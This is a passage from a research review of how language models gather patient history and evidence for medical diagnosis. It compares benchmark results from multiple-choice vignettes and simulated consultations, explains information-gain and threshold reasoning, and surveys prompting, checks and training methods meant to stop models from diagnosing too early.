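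Dermatologists read 45 of GPT-4's conversations about skin cases to see whether it had missed relevant facts. They judged the relevant history complete in 32 conversations (71%) and incomplete in the other 13. They also judged that 24 conversations (53%) had narrowed the case to a single most likely diagnosis by the time GPT-4 stopped. At least eight conversations therefore contained a complete history that did not single out one disease. The researchers had picked cases whose full vignettes did point to a single diagnosis, so those eight conversations probably lacked information other than history, such as a doctor's description of the rash. The sample is small, and diagnosing skin disease depends on appearance more than diagnosing most illnesses does.

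The ratings of the other models also show that collecting facts and using them are separate abilities. LLaMA-2 took a complete history in 51% of its rated conversations, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 was far more accurate in conversation over the full set of cases.

### Newer models, larger and smaller drops

CRAFT-MD ran two versions of Mistral, which gives a small test of whether the drop shrinks as models improve. The drop was larger for the newer version, with or without options. With options, the newer version gained 19.6 points on the vignettes but only 9.5 in conversation. Without options, it gained 4.8 on the vignettes and lost 1.5 in conversation.

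AgentClinic, the test with a separate model for examination findings and test results, gave similar results. Schmidgall and colleagues compared seven models' accuracy on its MedQA cases with their scores on ordinary MedQA questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% of the simulated patients correctly, GPT-4 51.6%, GPT-4o 34.2% and Llama 2 4.5%. MedQA scores predicted these results only weakly, and in the worst instances accuracy fell to below a tenth of the MedQA score. GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor, GPT-4, on these cases and on the hospital records. Part of the fall from MedQA scores comes from losing the answer options, which MedQA questions have and AgentClinic's cases don't.

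AgentClinic is now one of 30 medical tests in *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite that covers 61 models. GPT-5.2 came first on the open-ended tests. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the tests with fixed answers but eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones. These rankings pool many tests, most of which involve no conversation, so they are weak evidence of how well either model takes a history.

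In May 2026, Zhan, Qiu and colleagues published a stricter paired experiment, *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested 15 models on 468 cases from exam questions, hospital data and published case reports, with 78 cases for each of six groups of diseases. In one task the model read the complete record. In the other it started with the patient's basic details and main complaint and had ten turns. In each turn it could request a section of the record, such as the history of the present illness or the physical examination, or order a named test. The simulated patient copied the relevant passage word for word, so the wording was the same in both tasks.

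Accuracy fell by an average of 12.75 percentage points, from about 48% with the full record to about 35%. Every model became less accurate, by between 8 and 24 points. The researchers also asked the models for three pieces of evidence to support each diagnosis, and the share of cases with fully sound evidence fell about twice as far as accuracy. Some correct diagnoses were evidently lucky, or at least poorly supported.

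In two of the experiment's comparisons, the model that scored higher on the full records scored lower when it had to ask for information, so choosing by full-record scores would have meant choosing the worse questioner. Each comparison was between an ordinary Qwen2.5 model and one of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on worked examples of reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek's version scored 53.4% on the full records against the ordinary model's 49.4%, but 33.9% against 39.1% when the models had to ask. At 14 billion parameters, it scored 47.0% against 42.5% on the full records, but 23.3% against 34.0% when the models had to ask.

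*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, September 2026) found much larger drops in accuracy. Its 1,387 cases came from two collections of exam questions, one of them MedQA, and from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4o sorted each case into a record with 24 fields, such as when the symptoms began, past illnesses and tobacco use, and three resident physicians corrected the records against the originals. Each of 15 doctor models then made a diagnosis from the record and, separately, from a conversation of up to 20 turns with a simulated patient who knew only what was in the record. Neither task had answer options. Accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower in the conversations, depending on the model, and 29 points lower on average.

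The table sets some results from the two experiments side by side.

| Model | Experiment | Full record | By asking | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zhan and colleagues | 65.2% | 49.4% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Zhan and colleagues | 59.4% | 48.3% | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Zhan and colleagues | 59.2% | 46.2% | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mohamed and colleagues | 66.1% | 27.1% | 39.0 |
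| Kimi K2.5 | Mohamed and colleagues | 72.0% | 41.9% | 30.1 |
| GLM-5 | Mohamed and colleagues | 64.7% | 31.2% | 33.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mohamed and colleagues | 63.5% | 24.7% | 38.8 |
| Phi-4 | Mohamed and colleagues | 33.2% | 19.8% | 13.4 |

DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell three times as much in the second experiment as in the first, so the size of a drop depends partly on the test. Under the rules of Zhan and colleagues, a model questioning the man with chest pain could request the history of the present illness, and it would probably learn about the sharpness, the posture and the cold in a single reply. In MedRoundsQA, it would have to think of each topic and pick the facts out of a patient's ordinary speech. Phi-4 got only a third of the cases right from the full record, so it had less accuracy to lose, and its small drop is not a sign of skill.

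These paired results do not include the newest models. GPT-5 also lost accuracy on EviMed, another test of information gathering. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as recent as Claude Opus 5 in November 2026, but only in complete simulated consultations. To pass a case, a model had to make sound clinical decisions, communicate well and use its software tools correctly, and the best model passed 23.4% of the cases. Claude Opus 5 was among the leaders on clinical decisions but often failed on tool use, so a low pass rate on this test can have little to do with questioning. Models that asked more questions tended to make better clinical decisions, but they also made more factual errors when talking to patients. These are associations across a few models, and longer conversations leave more room for errors.

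### Facts that questions cannot bring out

The drop may not be due entirely to poor questioning, since many of the vignettes contain findings that no patient could report. An exam question about pericarditis, for example, might mention a scratching sound over the heart and an electrocardiogram typical of the disease. In CRAFT-MD, the doctor model's instructions covered only the history, although some vignettes also gave examination and laboratory results. A model that took a perfect history from such a patient would still have had less information than a model that read the vignette.

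The two 2026 experiments reduce this problem, and the drop remains in both. Zhan and colleagues let the doctor model request examinations and tests, while Mohamed and colleagues gave it the findings and results in its instructions. Missing findings therefore can't explain the 29 points that the average model lost in MedRoundsQA. They may well explain a good part of the drop in CRAFT-MD, judging by the eight skin cases with complete histories.

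Knowing which findings to ask for is difficult even when access to them is free. Zhan and colleagues saw the steepest falls in neurological, metabolic and kidney cases. They attribute these falls to diagnoses that depend on a detailed examination of the nerves or on patterns across several blood tests. The falls were smaller for heart and lung diseases, where the typical symptoms lead more directly to a diagnosis. By that reasoning, the man with chest pain would be one of the easier patients.

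A conversation also differs from a record in how the patient talks. Mohamed and colleagues had the same simulated patient play people with different levels of education while keeping the facts of the case fixed. One version could not read or write and used simple, vague language, and another had medical training. Accuracy differed by 7 to 8 points between the lowest and highest levels. A patient with medical training speaks almost like a vignette, and may also volunteer more than they are asked. So models lose some accuracy in conversation because they have to understand what patients say, as doctors do, and some because those patients leave information out.

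### Hints from the answer options

Answer options raise a model's score at every stage, and they help most when it has the least information. Given only the opening complaint, GPT-4 diagnosed 52.0% of CRAFT-MD's patients correctly with four options and 13.3% without them. Options therefore hide much of the accuracy a model loses by failing to ask questions. In conversation, GPT-4 kept 76% of its vignette accuracy with options and 54% without them.

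Mohamed and colleagues found that removing the answer options from complete cases, without any conversation, lowered models' scores by 10 to 26 points. Putting the same cases into the 24-field format lowered them by only a few more. An experiment that compares a multiple-choice score with an open-ended conversation would mistakenly count the loss from removing the options as part of the drop caused by conversation. MedRoundsQA avoids this by leaving out the options in both tasks.

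Without its answer options, an exam case may fit several diseases. Experts who read the skin cases in CRAFT-MD found this in some of the public ones. The grading accepted a broader name for the correct disease but rejected a narrower one, because the case might not justify the extra detail. If the reference answer was "pericarditis", "viral pericarditis" would have been marked wrong. Johri and colleagues repeated the analysis on skin cases with one clear diagnosis. Accuracy rose but was still lower in conversation than with vignettes.

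One dermatologist scored 86% on the skin vignettes with the answer options, and another scored 87% without them. Neither questioned the simulated patient, so their scores do not show how much lower a doctor would score if they had to gather the information that way.

### Doctors with the same simulated patient

A drop in accuracy is evidence of poor questioning only if a good questioner would have lost less. In the experiment by Nendaz and colleagues, students and doctors who had to ask questions scored 28 points lower than those who read a vignette. The average drop for AI models in MedRoundsQA was 29 points. The cases and scoring differed too much for a direct comparison, but drops of this size clearly occur in people too.

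*MedRoundsQA* is one of the few studies that test doctors on the same simulator as the models, though it is small. Three resident physicians each questioned its simulated patient about 60 difficult cases, with the same 20-turn limit as the models. They diagnosed 29, 31 and 27 cases correctly, an average of 48%, and used about seven turns per case. Five models averaged 27% and used about twelve turns. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, diagnosed 19 cases correctly, eight fewer than the lowest-scoring resident.

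This is good evidence that the simulated patient can supply enough information for a diagnosis more often than the models reached one. It is weaker evidence about why the models failed, because the residents did not also read the full records of these cases. The residents may have asked better questions or known more about the diseases. The choice of cases may also have favoured them. Mohamed and colleagues rated difficulty by how much four other language models reasoned, disagreed and expressed doubt about each case. If they used that rating to choose the 60 cases, they chose cases that are hard for language models in particular. However, physicians who rated 90 cases without seeing the difficulty labels agreed with them 89% of the time.

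*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) also had doctors and a model question the same trained actors, but it included no full-record version, so it could not measure a drop in performance.

### Why the conversations failed

Mohamed and colleagues also looked for the causes of failure by hand-labelling the errors in 943 conversations where GPT-4o, DeepSeek or Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a wrong answer. A conversation could have more than one label.

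| Type of failure | Share of failed conversations |
|---|---|
| The model hedged or recommended further investigation, although it had enough evidence | 40% |
| The model never asked one or more decisive questions | 30% |
| The model named a broad syndrome when the case supported a specific disease | 13% |
| The model produced no usable diagnosis | 9% |

The man with chest pain would fall in the second row if the model never asked about posture or recent illness. He would fall in the first if the model learned all four decisive facts and finished with "pericarditis or a heart attack, needs an electrocardiogram". The scoring rules count that answer as wrong because it does not commit to one disease. But the instructions may have encouraged such answers, since they asked the model to play a careful family doctor and end with a "provisional diagnosis". Some of the 40% is therefore probably reasonable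 caution that the test penalises. In the rest, the model failed to draw a conclusion from evidence it already had, so better questions would not have helped.

Zhan and colleagues report findings that seem to contradict this. When models had to ask for information, many cases went from a fully correct diagnosis to a wrong one rather than to a vaguer, partly correct one. Zhan and colleagues conclude that models do not become more cautious when information is missing. But their scoring puts an answer that names only a symptom in the same category as a wrong disease, so some of what they count as overconfidence could be the evasive language that Mohamed and colleagues describe.

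The number of questions a model asked was also a poor guide to its accuracy. Kimi K2.5 brought out only 14% of the available fields but had the best accuracy in conversation, at 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought out 30% and had the longest conversations, but its accuracy was 24.7%. The share of fields is a crude measure, because some of the 24 fields hold examination findings that the model already had and so had no reason to ask about. Even so, a model that asks a few well-chosen questions can beat one that asks many.

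Still, counting unasked questions can understate how poor the questioning was. In a separate review of 100 failed conversations, clinicians found that 57% had become repetitive or empty and that 49% showed the model fixed on an early hypothesis despite contrary evidence. For example, a model that has settled on a heart attack may ask the decisive question, about posture, and then disregard the answer. That conversation would not count as missing a question, even though the model closed the case too early.

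A cause's share of the failed conversations can differ from its share of the drop in accuracy. GPT-4o was wrong on 32.5% of the cases when it read the full record and on 68.4% when it had to ask. If it also failed in conversation on every case it had failed from the record, then nearly half of its failed conversations were about patients it could not have diagnosed even with all the facts. Unasked questions caused 28% of GPT-4o's failed conversations. If most of those conversations were about these patients, unasked questions explain little of the drop, but if none were, they explain about half of it. Labelling only the conversations about cases that a model had solved from the full record would show how much of the drop they explain.

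## Experiments on which question to ask and when to stop

Leaving out a question lowers a doctor model's accuracy only if the answer would have changed its diagnosis. Decision theory provides a way to calculate the value of a question and a rule for when to stop asking. Most experiments approximate this calculation with rougher measures, such as the model's own confidence or an annotator's judgment that the evidence is sufficient.

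### What a question is worth

Suppose a doctor has narrowed the man's diagnosis to pericarditis or a heart attack and thinks them equally likely. Suppose also that leaning forward eases the pain in 80% of patients with pericarditis and 10% of patients with a heart attack. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) Among 200 such patients, 100 with each disease, 90 would say that leaning forward helps, and 80 of them have pericarditis, so a "yes" raises the probability of pericarditis from 0.50 to 0.89. Of the 110 who would say "no", 20 have pericarditis, so a "no" lowers the probability to 0.18.

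Now suppose the doctor asks whether the man's father had heart disease, and 30% of patients with pericarditis and 40% of those with a heart attack would say yes. A "yes" lowers the probability of pericarditis to 0.43 and a "no" raises it to 0.54, so neither answer helps the doctor much.

Information theory puts a number on the difference. If p is the probability of pericarditis, the doctor's uncertainty, called entropy, is

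H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The unit is the bit. Uncertainty is 1 bit when the two diseases are equally likely and 0 when the doctor is sure. The expected information gain of a question is the uncertainty before asking minus the average uncertainty afterwards, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

Gain = H(before) − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)]

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Pericarditis after "yes" | Pericarditis after "no" | Average uncertainty left | Expected gain |
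|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does leaning forward ease it? | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.60 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Did your father have heart disease? | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |

By this measure, the question about posture is worth about fifty times as much as the one about the father. But a question's value depends on what the doctor already knows. Once the man has said that leaning forward helps, asking whether lying flat makes the pain worse adds little, because patients who say yes to one usually say yes to the other. The question about the father would be worth more if the doctor were choosing between a heart attack and a strained muscle.

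### When another question no longer matters

Information gain doesn't account for consequences. Suppose the doctor can either treat the man for pericarditis at home or send him to hospital with a suspected heart attack, and that sending home a man with a heart attack is 19 times as harmful as sending a man with pericarditis to hospital unnecessarily. If p is the probability of pericarditis, home treatment is better only if 19 × (1 − p) is less than p, that is, if p is above 0.95.

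The question about posture provides 0.40 bits of information on average, but even a "yes" raises the probability of pericarditis only to 0.89, which is not enough for the doctor to choose home treatment. Suppose the doctor then asks about a recent cold, which 60% of patients with pericarditis and 10% of those with a heart attack would report. If the answers are independent within each disease, a second "yes" raises the probability to 0.98. A question about the father is then not worth asking, because the probability would be 0.97 or 0.98 after either answer and the doctor would still choose home treatment. If the man had said that leaning forward did not help, even a recent cold would have raised the probability only to 0.57, so the doctor could have sent him to hospital without asking about it.

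Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out this logic for medical tests that carry risks. They showed that a doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above an upper one. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change the decision. Questions take little more than time, so the zone between their thresholds is wide. A doctor model can fail by stopping while the probability is still in that zone, which is premature closure, or by continuing to ask after the probability has left it.

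### Giving a model the option to ask

In the 2024 MEDIQ experiments, Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3. The models never asked anything unprompted, so the researchers told them they could either ask a question or choose an answer at each turn. Most models still asked nothing in most cases. On average, accuracy was 11.3% lower in relative terms than when the models had to answer immediately from the same opening information. GPT-3.5, for example, answered 55.8% of the exam cases correctly with the full record, 45.6% with only the opening information, and 42.2% when it could ask questions.

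GPT-3.5 was less accurate when it could ask questions than when it answered at once, even though it could always decline to ask. Li and colleagues found that it asked some questions the patient's record couldn't answer and often repeated questions. Deleting either the unanswerable or the repeated exchanges before the model chose its answer raised accuracy by about 2 points. Deleting the repeats and rewriting the rest as a paragraph raised it by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above answering at once. The questions had therefore brought out useful facts, but GPT-3.5 used them poorly when they were scattered through a conversation.

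The researchers got a larger improvement by separating the decision to stop from the answer. Before each turn, the model judged whether it knew enough and could answer only if its confidence passed a set level. In the best version, the model wrote out its reasons and rated its confidence on a five-point scale three times, and the program averaged the ratings. Accuracy rose by a relative 22.3% over models that merely had the option to ask. The gain over answering at once was 12.1%, and this version closed only about half of the accuracy gap between having the opening information and having the full record.

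Part of the gain from the check came from stopping later, since a stricter confidence level led to more questions and higher accuracy. The questions also improved when the program passed the model's reasons to the step that wrote the next question. In one example, the model noted that the patient had listed current medicines but no history of liver disease, then asked about yellowing skin and dark urine. Requiring a fixed number of questions did not work as well, because accuracy fell once the number became too high.

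These results come from old models and multiple-choice cases, and the models could see the answer options while deciding what to ask. The results don't show whether a model stops early because it misjudges the evidence or because it can't think of a good question. An experimenter can separate these causes by supplying the evidence without requiring the model to ask for it.

### Answers that come before the evidence

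Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested when models stop gathering evidence. Their test, MedEVM, splits 1,050 published case reports into single observations, about 26 per case, and reveals one per turn in the order of the original report. The doctor model sees ten candidate diagnoses from the start. After each observation, it either waits for the next one or gives its only answer.

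Each case has a marked sufficiency point, the first observation at which the evidence rules out the nine wrong candidates. Three AI models from different companies placed it independently, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds then checked 200 cases, and the majority accepted 94% of them. The sufficiency point is a strict standard, and on average it comes at observation 21. In one case, a man loses hearing in an ear that was repaired 21 years earlier, and surgeons find thick brown fluid and clay-like material inside it. The sufficiency point comes two observations later, when a microscope slide shows fungal threads, but a doctor might reasonably have suspected a fungus before then. An answer before the sufficiency point is therefore early by this standard, but not always careless.

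However, many of the early answers were clearly careless. The table shows results for the seven models that Feng and colleagues tested with and without thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it replies. Accuracy is the share of submitted answers that were correct.

| Model | Early answers | Early answers, thinking | Accuracy | Accuracy, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
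| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 99.7% | 30.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 99.6% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

Random guessing among ten candidates would be right 10% of the time, so several of these models did little better than chance with thinking on. Even when answers up to two turns early are counted as on time, to allow for some error in the sufficiency point, the models with thinking on still answered too soon in 85.5% to 98.4% of cases.

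Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, answered early in only about one case in six without thinking. This doesn't show that they recognised when the evidence was sufficient, because in about a third of cases they never answered, even after seeing every observation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also never answered in 37% of cases.

Feng and colleagues also recorded the probability each model gave to each of the ten candidates at every turn. In cases the models had not yet answered by the sufficiency point, they gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of between 0.70 and 0.86. They therefore had much of the medical knowledge they needed but misjudged when to use it. This is only a partial test, because the average excludes cases a model had already answered too early.

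#### Changing the order

Feng and colleagues tested whether the order of the facts affected the diagnosis, which it should not under Bayes's theorem. They shuffled the observations that came before the sufficiency point and left the rest in place. The final outcome changed in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model. Many of these changes occurred because the new order led the model to answer at a different point, with different evidence. But even when a model waited until the sufficiency point under both orders, and so had seen the same facts, the outcomes differed in up to 20.6% of cases.

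Some of that disagreement is instability unrelated to how models weigh evidence. When the researchers only reassigned the letters A to J among the ten candidates, the outcome changed in 9.7% to 28.8% of cases. The effect of order is therefore probably smaller than the raw figures. Even so, two equally thorough histories could lead a doctor model to different diagnoses if they brought out the facts in a different order.

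#### Holding back the early answers

To test whether answering early causes wrong diagnoses, Feng and colleagues reran the cases that each model had answered too soon. The program changed every attempt to answer before the sufficiency point into a decision to wait, and after that point the model could choose freely. Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points, depending on the model. Far more cases changed from failures to correct answers than the reverse.

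The gain applies only to cases that a model had first answered early. Kimi K2.5 answered early in 15.8% of cases, so its accuracy over the whole test would rise by about 5 to 8 percentage points. The program also used the location of the sufficiency point, which would not be known in a clinic. The result shows that premature closure lowers accuracy and that models often reach the right answer if something makes them wait, but not that they could learn to wait unaided.

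MedEVM also cannot show whether a model would have asked for the evidence, because a model that delays its answer automatically receives the next observation. In a real conversation, it would have to ask another question, and delaying would help little if its questions were poor. Feng and colleagues leave active questioning to later work. The instructions may also have encouraged the models to answer early, since they told them to answer as soon as the evidence singled out one candidate and described the task as choosing from a list, not a real clinical examination.

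### Thinking mode in an interview

Thinking mode had the opposite effect in a study of history-taking without diagnosis, *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, 2026). The study used Qwen3-14B, one of the models in MedEVM, to interview patients before they saw a doctor. Six people without medical training played the patients in 66 cases, and each played the same patients in every version of the experiment. Three physicians checked each transcript against a list of the case's facts and recorded the share that the chatbot covered.

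The prompt was either minimal or detailed, and thinking was either on or off. The detailed prompt set out an order of topics, from the main symptom to past illness, family history, and smoking and alcohol. Thinking raised coverage from 54.0% to 60.5% with the minimal prompt and from 59.8% to 72.3% with the detailed prompt. A commercial symptom checker with fixed multiple-choice questions covered 51.1%. The table shows where thinking helped with the detailed prompt.

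| Topic | Coverage without thinking | Coverage with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Main symptom | 77.3% | 79.0% |
| Other symptoms | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Past illness | 36.0% | 93.0% |
| Family history | 7.1% | 98.2% |
| Social history | 12.0% | 45.3% |

Thinking added almost nothing on the main symptom, but it helped the chatbot get through the remaining topics before a 15-turn limit that it had not been told about. Without thinking, the chatbot tended to stay on the topics early in the prompt. It also repeated questions more often, in 7 of the 66 interviews with the detailed prompt, compared with 4 when thinking was on.

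These results are compatible with MedEVM's, because the two tasks reward different things. The interviewer had a list of topics to cover and no diagnosis to give, and reasoning before each turn probably helped it keep track of what was left. In MedEVM, the model had to decide after each fact whether it knew enough, and reasoning seems to have made it more likely to stop and answer. This may be partly because developers usually train reasoning models to finish their reasoning with an answer, but neither study tested that explanation.

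Coverage is also a different goal from a correct diagnosis. The father's heart attack provided 0.01 bits of information in the earlier calculation, but it would count as much towards coverage as the effect of posture. A thorough interviewer may also stop at the wrong time. A direct test would let one model question the same patients with thinking on and off, allow it to diagnose at any turn, and score its coverage and the timing of its diagnosis.

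In a third experiment, reported in *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models ask simulated patients exactly ten questions and then list the most likely diseases. The patients were based on records from a Chinese hospital and an American intensive-care database. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, ranked the correct disease first in 36% of the Chinese cases and 24% of the American ones. The best non-reasoning models did so in 34% and 23%. Reasoning therefore made little difference when the number of questions was fixed.

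Doubling the number of questions to twenty did not significantly improve any model's results, and many models did slightly worse. Sun and colleagues traced the problem to the start of the consultation, when a doctor has to form a first list of possible diagnoses. They gave the models a list of ten diseases that included the right one and let them ask questions to choose among them. DeepSeek R1 then diagnosed 43% of the American patients correctly, compared with 38% when it read the complete record. The list was a strong hint, so this is not a fair comparison of asking with reading, but the result suggests that models ask better questions when they have specific diseases to tell apart. That fits the calculation of information gain, which requires a set of candidate diseases to work out which question separates them.

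### Prompts and rules that delay the diagnosis

The simplest way to stop a model from answering early is to tell it to be careful. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on Safe-Psych, a set of 1,048 anonymised notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Each note has up to five sections, such as the presenting symptoms, the psychiatric history and the psychiatrist's examination. Two psychiatrists marked the first section at which a diagnosis was justified, and a third settled disagreements over whether the note was sufficient for a diagnosis at all. A model acting as the doctor received one section at a time and could diagnose, ask for more information or decline to diagnose.

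Given a neutral prompt to make a diagnosis, most models diagnosed too early. The psychiatrists thought that most cases needed more information after the first section. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.6 and a Mistral model asked for more information over half of the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than 10% of the time. The models were partly just following the prompt, which requested a diagnosis. But the prompt also included a note that more information might become available, which a clinician would have taken as a reason to wait.

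A second prompt told the models to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient and otherwise to ask for what was missing. Early diagnoses fell sharply and more diagnoses came on time, but the models also missed many diagnoses altogether. The same trade-off appeared when the models read the whole note at once and could decline to diagnose. Most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists had judged insufficient. Mistral did better on those patients, but it declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient.

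In the chest pain calculation, a cautious prompt raises the probability the model requires before acting, perhaps from 0.8 to 0.95, but doesn't make its estimate of that probability more accurate. A model that can't tell a strong case from a weak one will then wait too long in both. A larger reasoning budget improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's diagnoses but did not remove the trade-off.

In Safe-Psych, any specific request brings the next section of the note, so asking for an irrelevant detail works as well as asking for the decisive one. Only 9% of the notes were insufficient, so the figures for those patients are unstable. Diagnoses made on time were more accurate than early ones, but the two groups contained different cases, and those with obvious diagnoses may also have been easier to time correctly.

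Some developers use a fixed rule, rather than the model's judgement, to decide when the model can make a diagnosis. Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*, built a system that blocks any diagnosis until it has recorded eight details of the main symptom: onset, location, duration, character, what makes it better or worse, whether it spreads, timing and severity. On 150 simulated cases, the full system reached 49.3% accuracy, 11.3 points above a version without the rule. But the full system drew five sets of diagnoses and was scored as correct if any of them included the right disease, while the simpler version had one attempt. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from the extra guesses.

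For the man with chest pain, the rule would ensure that the system learned whether the pain was sharp and whether posture affected it, but not that it asked about recent illness, since a cold is not a detail of the pain. A fixed list also doesn't adapt to what the patient has already said, so it requires questions that could no longer change the decision.

Feng and colleagues tried a more flexible control, in which the model proposes a diagnosis but the system submits it only after a second call to the same model accepts it and quotes the supporting observations. A program checks that the quotations match the patient's record. The system also retrieves reference pages, compiled from other case reports, on the findings that distinguish similar diseases. Accuracy on MedEVM rose by 12.0 to 51.1 points in five models.

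Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most. Without the checks and reference pages, it was too cautious. It answered early in only 11.3% of cases but left 59.8% unanswered, so it got 34.2% of all cases right. With them, it left 8.4% unanswered and got 85.3% right. The rates without these aids can differ between experiments. Kimi K2.6 answered early in 49.6% of cases in this experiment and 17.0% in the earlier one, so small details of the set-up may affect them considerably.

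Checking with a second call was not enough without the reference pages. When the researchers removed the pages, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's early answers rose from 18% to 63% of the 200 cases in that comparison. A model that can't identify which finding separates two diseases can't detect that the finding is missing, and neither can a second copy of it. MEDIQ's confidence check also depends on the model's ability to detect missing findings.

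### Training a model to ask

Besides using prompts and checks, which do not change the model itself, researchers have trained models to ask questions. A model trained this way may learn what works on the simulated patient it is trained on rather than what works on people.

*Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions: A Case Study in Clinical Reasoning* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called ALFA. The team, which included several of the people who built MEDIQ, collected about 24,000 follow-up questions that people had written on r/AskDocs, an online forum where the public describes health problems. They defined a good question as one that is clear, focused, answerable by a patient, medically accurate and relevant to the diagnosis, and that does not steer the patient towards an answer the doctor already expects. A large language model rewrote a sample of the questions to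 be better or worse on one of these six qualities at a time. For instance, it might make "Does anything make the pain better or worse?" less clear by changing it to "How does the pain behave?" The team then trained two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, to prefer the better version of each pair.

To test it, they put the trained models into MEDIQ's simulator but let them write only the questions. The patient, the confidence check and the final diagnosis stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from the questions. (EviMed divides the work similarly, pairing one model that asks with another that reasons.) On 302 new cases from the forum, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 88.1%, cutting errors by 56.6%. Training on the original forum questions, without the pairs, had already raised it to 85.1%, so most of the gain came from examples of questions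 people ask. The six qualities added about 3 points.

The model that made the diagnosis got only 86.75% right when it received all the patient's information, and the best ALFA models did slightly better than that. The team takes this as a sign that good questions guide the reasoning as well as collecting facts, but the difference is about four cases out of 302 and could be chance. The records also contained only what forum members had learned from the patient, so the simulated patient could not answer better questions that the forum members hadn't asked.

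Questions that look good don't always help the diagnosis. In one version of the training, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's questions to those of the untrained model 98% of the time, and medical experts also rated them highly. But that version's diagnostic accuracy was 84.4%, lower than that of another version whose questions were preferred only 65% of the time. The quality that mattered most was avoiding leading questions. Leaving it out of the training lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 6 points. A doctor model that asks the man with chest pain "Is it a crushing pain, like a weight on your chest?" may get a polite "yes" and wrongly conclude that he is having a heart attack.

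The team also tested the models on MedQA exam cases, which differ considerably from forum posts. ALFA generally matched or beat models trained only on an overall judgement of better and worse, which is evidence that the skill carries over to new kinds of case. But the simulated patient was the same, so the result doesn't show whether the skill carries over to patients who ramble or misunderstand.

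Sun and colleagues used records from more than 3.5 million hospital visits in China and the United States instead of conversations. They trained one small model to choose the next question about the present illness and another to predict the disease, and attached both to Qwen2.5, a general language model. With ten questions, the combined system put the right disease first in 49% of the Chinese cases, compared with 34% for Qwen2.5 alone. Better questions probably explain only part of this gain, because the share of the recorded history that the conversation brought out rose less in those cases, from 60% to 67%.

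*Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DiagAgent, a model trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. It practised in a simulator trained on about 114,000 hospital records to generate a plausible result for any examination. DiagAgent earned rewards for diagnosing correctly, ordering examinations that the patient's doctors had also ordered, and finishing in few turns. Because it started with the patient's history, it learned which examinations to order and when to stop, but not what to ask a patient.

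On hospital cases like those in its training, DiagAgent reached 62.6% accuracy, 11.2 points above the next-best system and up from 34.9% for the model it was built on. It took more turns before deciding, averaging 6.7 against about 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, so at least some of its advantage came from not deciding early. Training the same base model to imitate recorded cases produced still longer consultations but only 47.6% accuracy. Practice with feedback therefore also taught DiagAgent to use its turns better.

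DiagAgent's lead shrank from 11.2 points to 3.7 on unfamiliar cases. On 1,507 cases from published reports, outpatient notes and an artificial data set, it got 63.8% right, against 60.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. These consultations took place in the simulator that DiagAgent had trained in, which may have favoured it. Physicians judged 95 of 100 simulated sets of results to be clinically coherent, but the simulator has the patient's final diagnosis when it generates a result, so its findings may still fit the disease more neatly than a hospital's do.

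In a separate test without the simulator, Qiu and colleagues gave each model the recorded results up to some point in a case and told it either to name the next examination or to make the diagnosis. On the unfamiliar cases, DiagAgent named an examination from the record 65.3% of the time, compared with 52.1% for GPT-4o, and diagnosed 92.6% of the cases correctly, compared with 87.1%. This is better evidence that DiagAgent's training carries beyond the simulator. But because the researchers told the model whether to order or to diagnose, the test does not measure when DiagAgent would have stopped. It also counts an examination as right if the original doctors happened to order it.

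## How information gathering is scored

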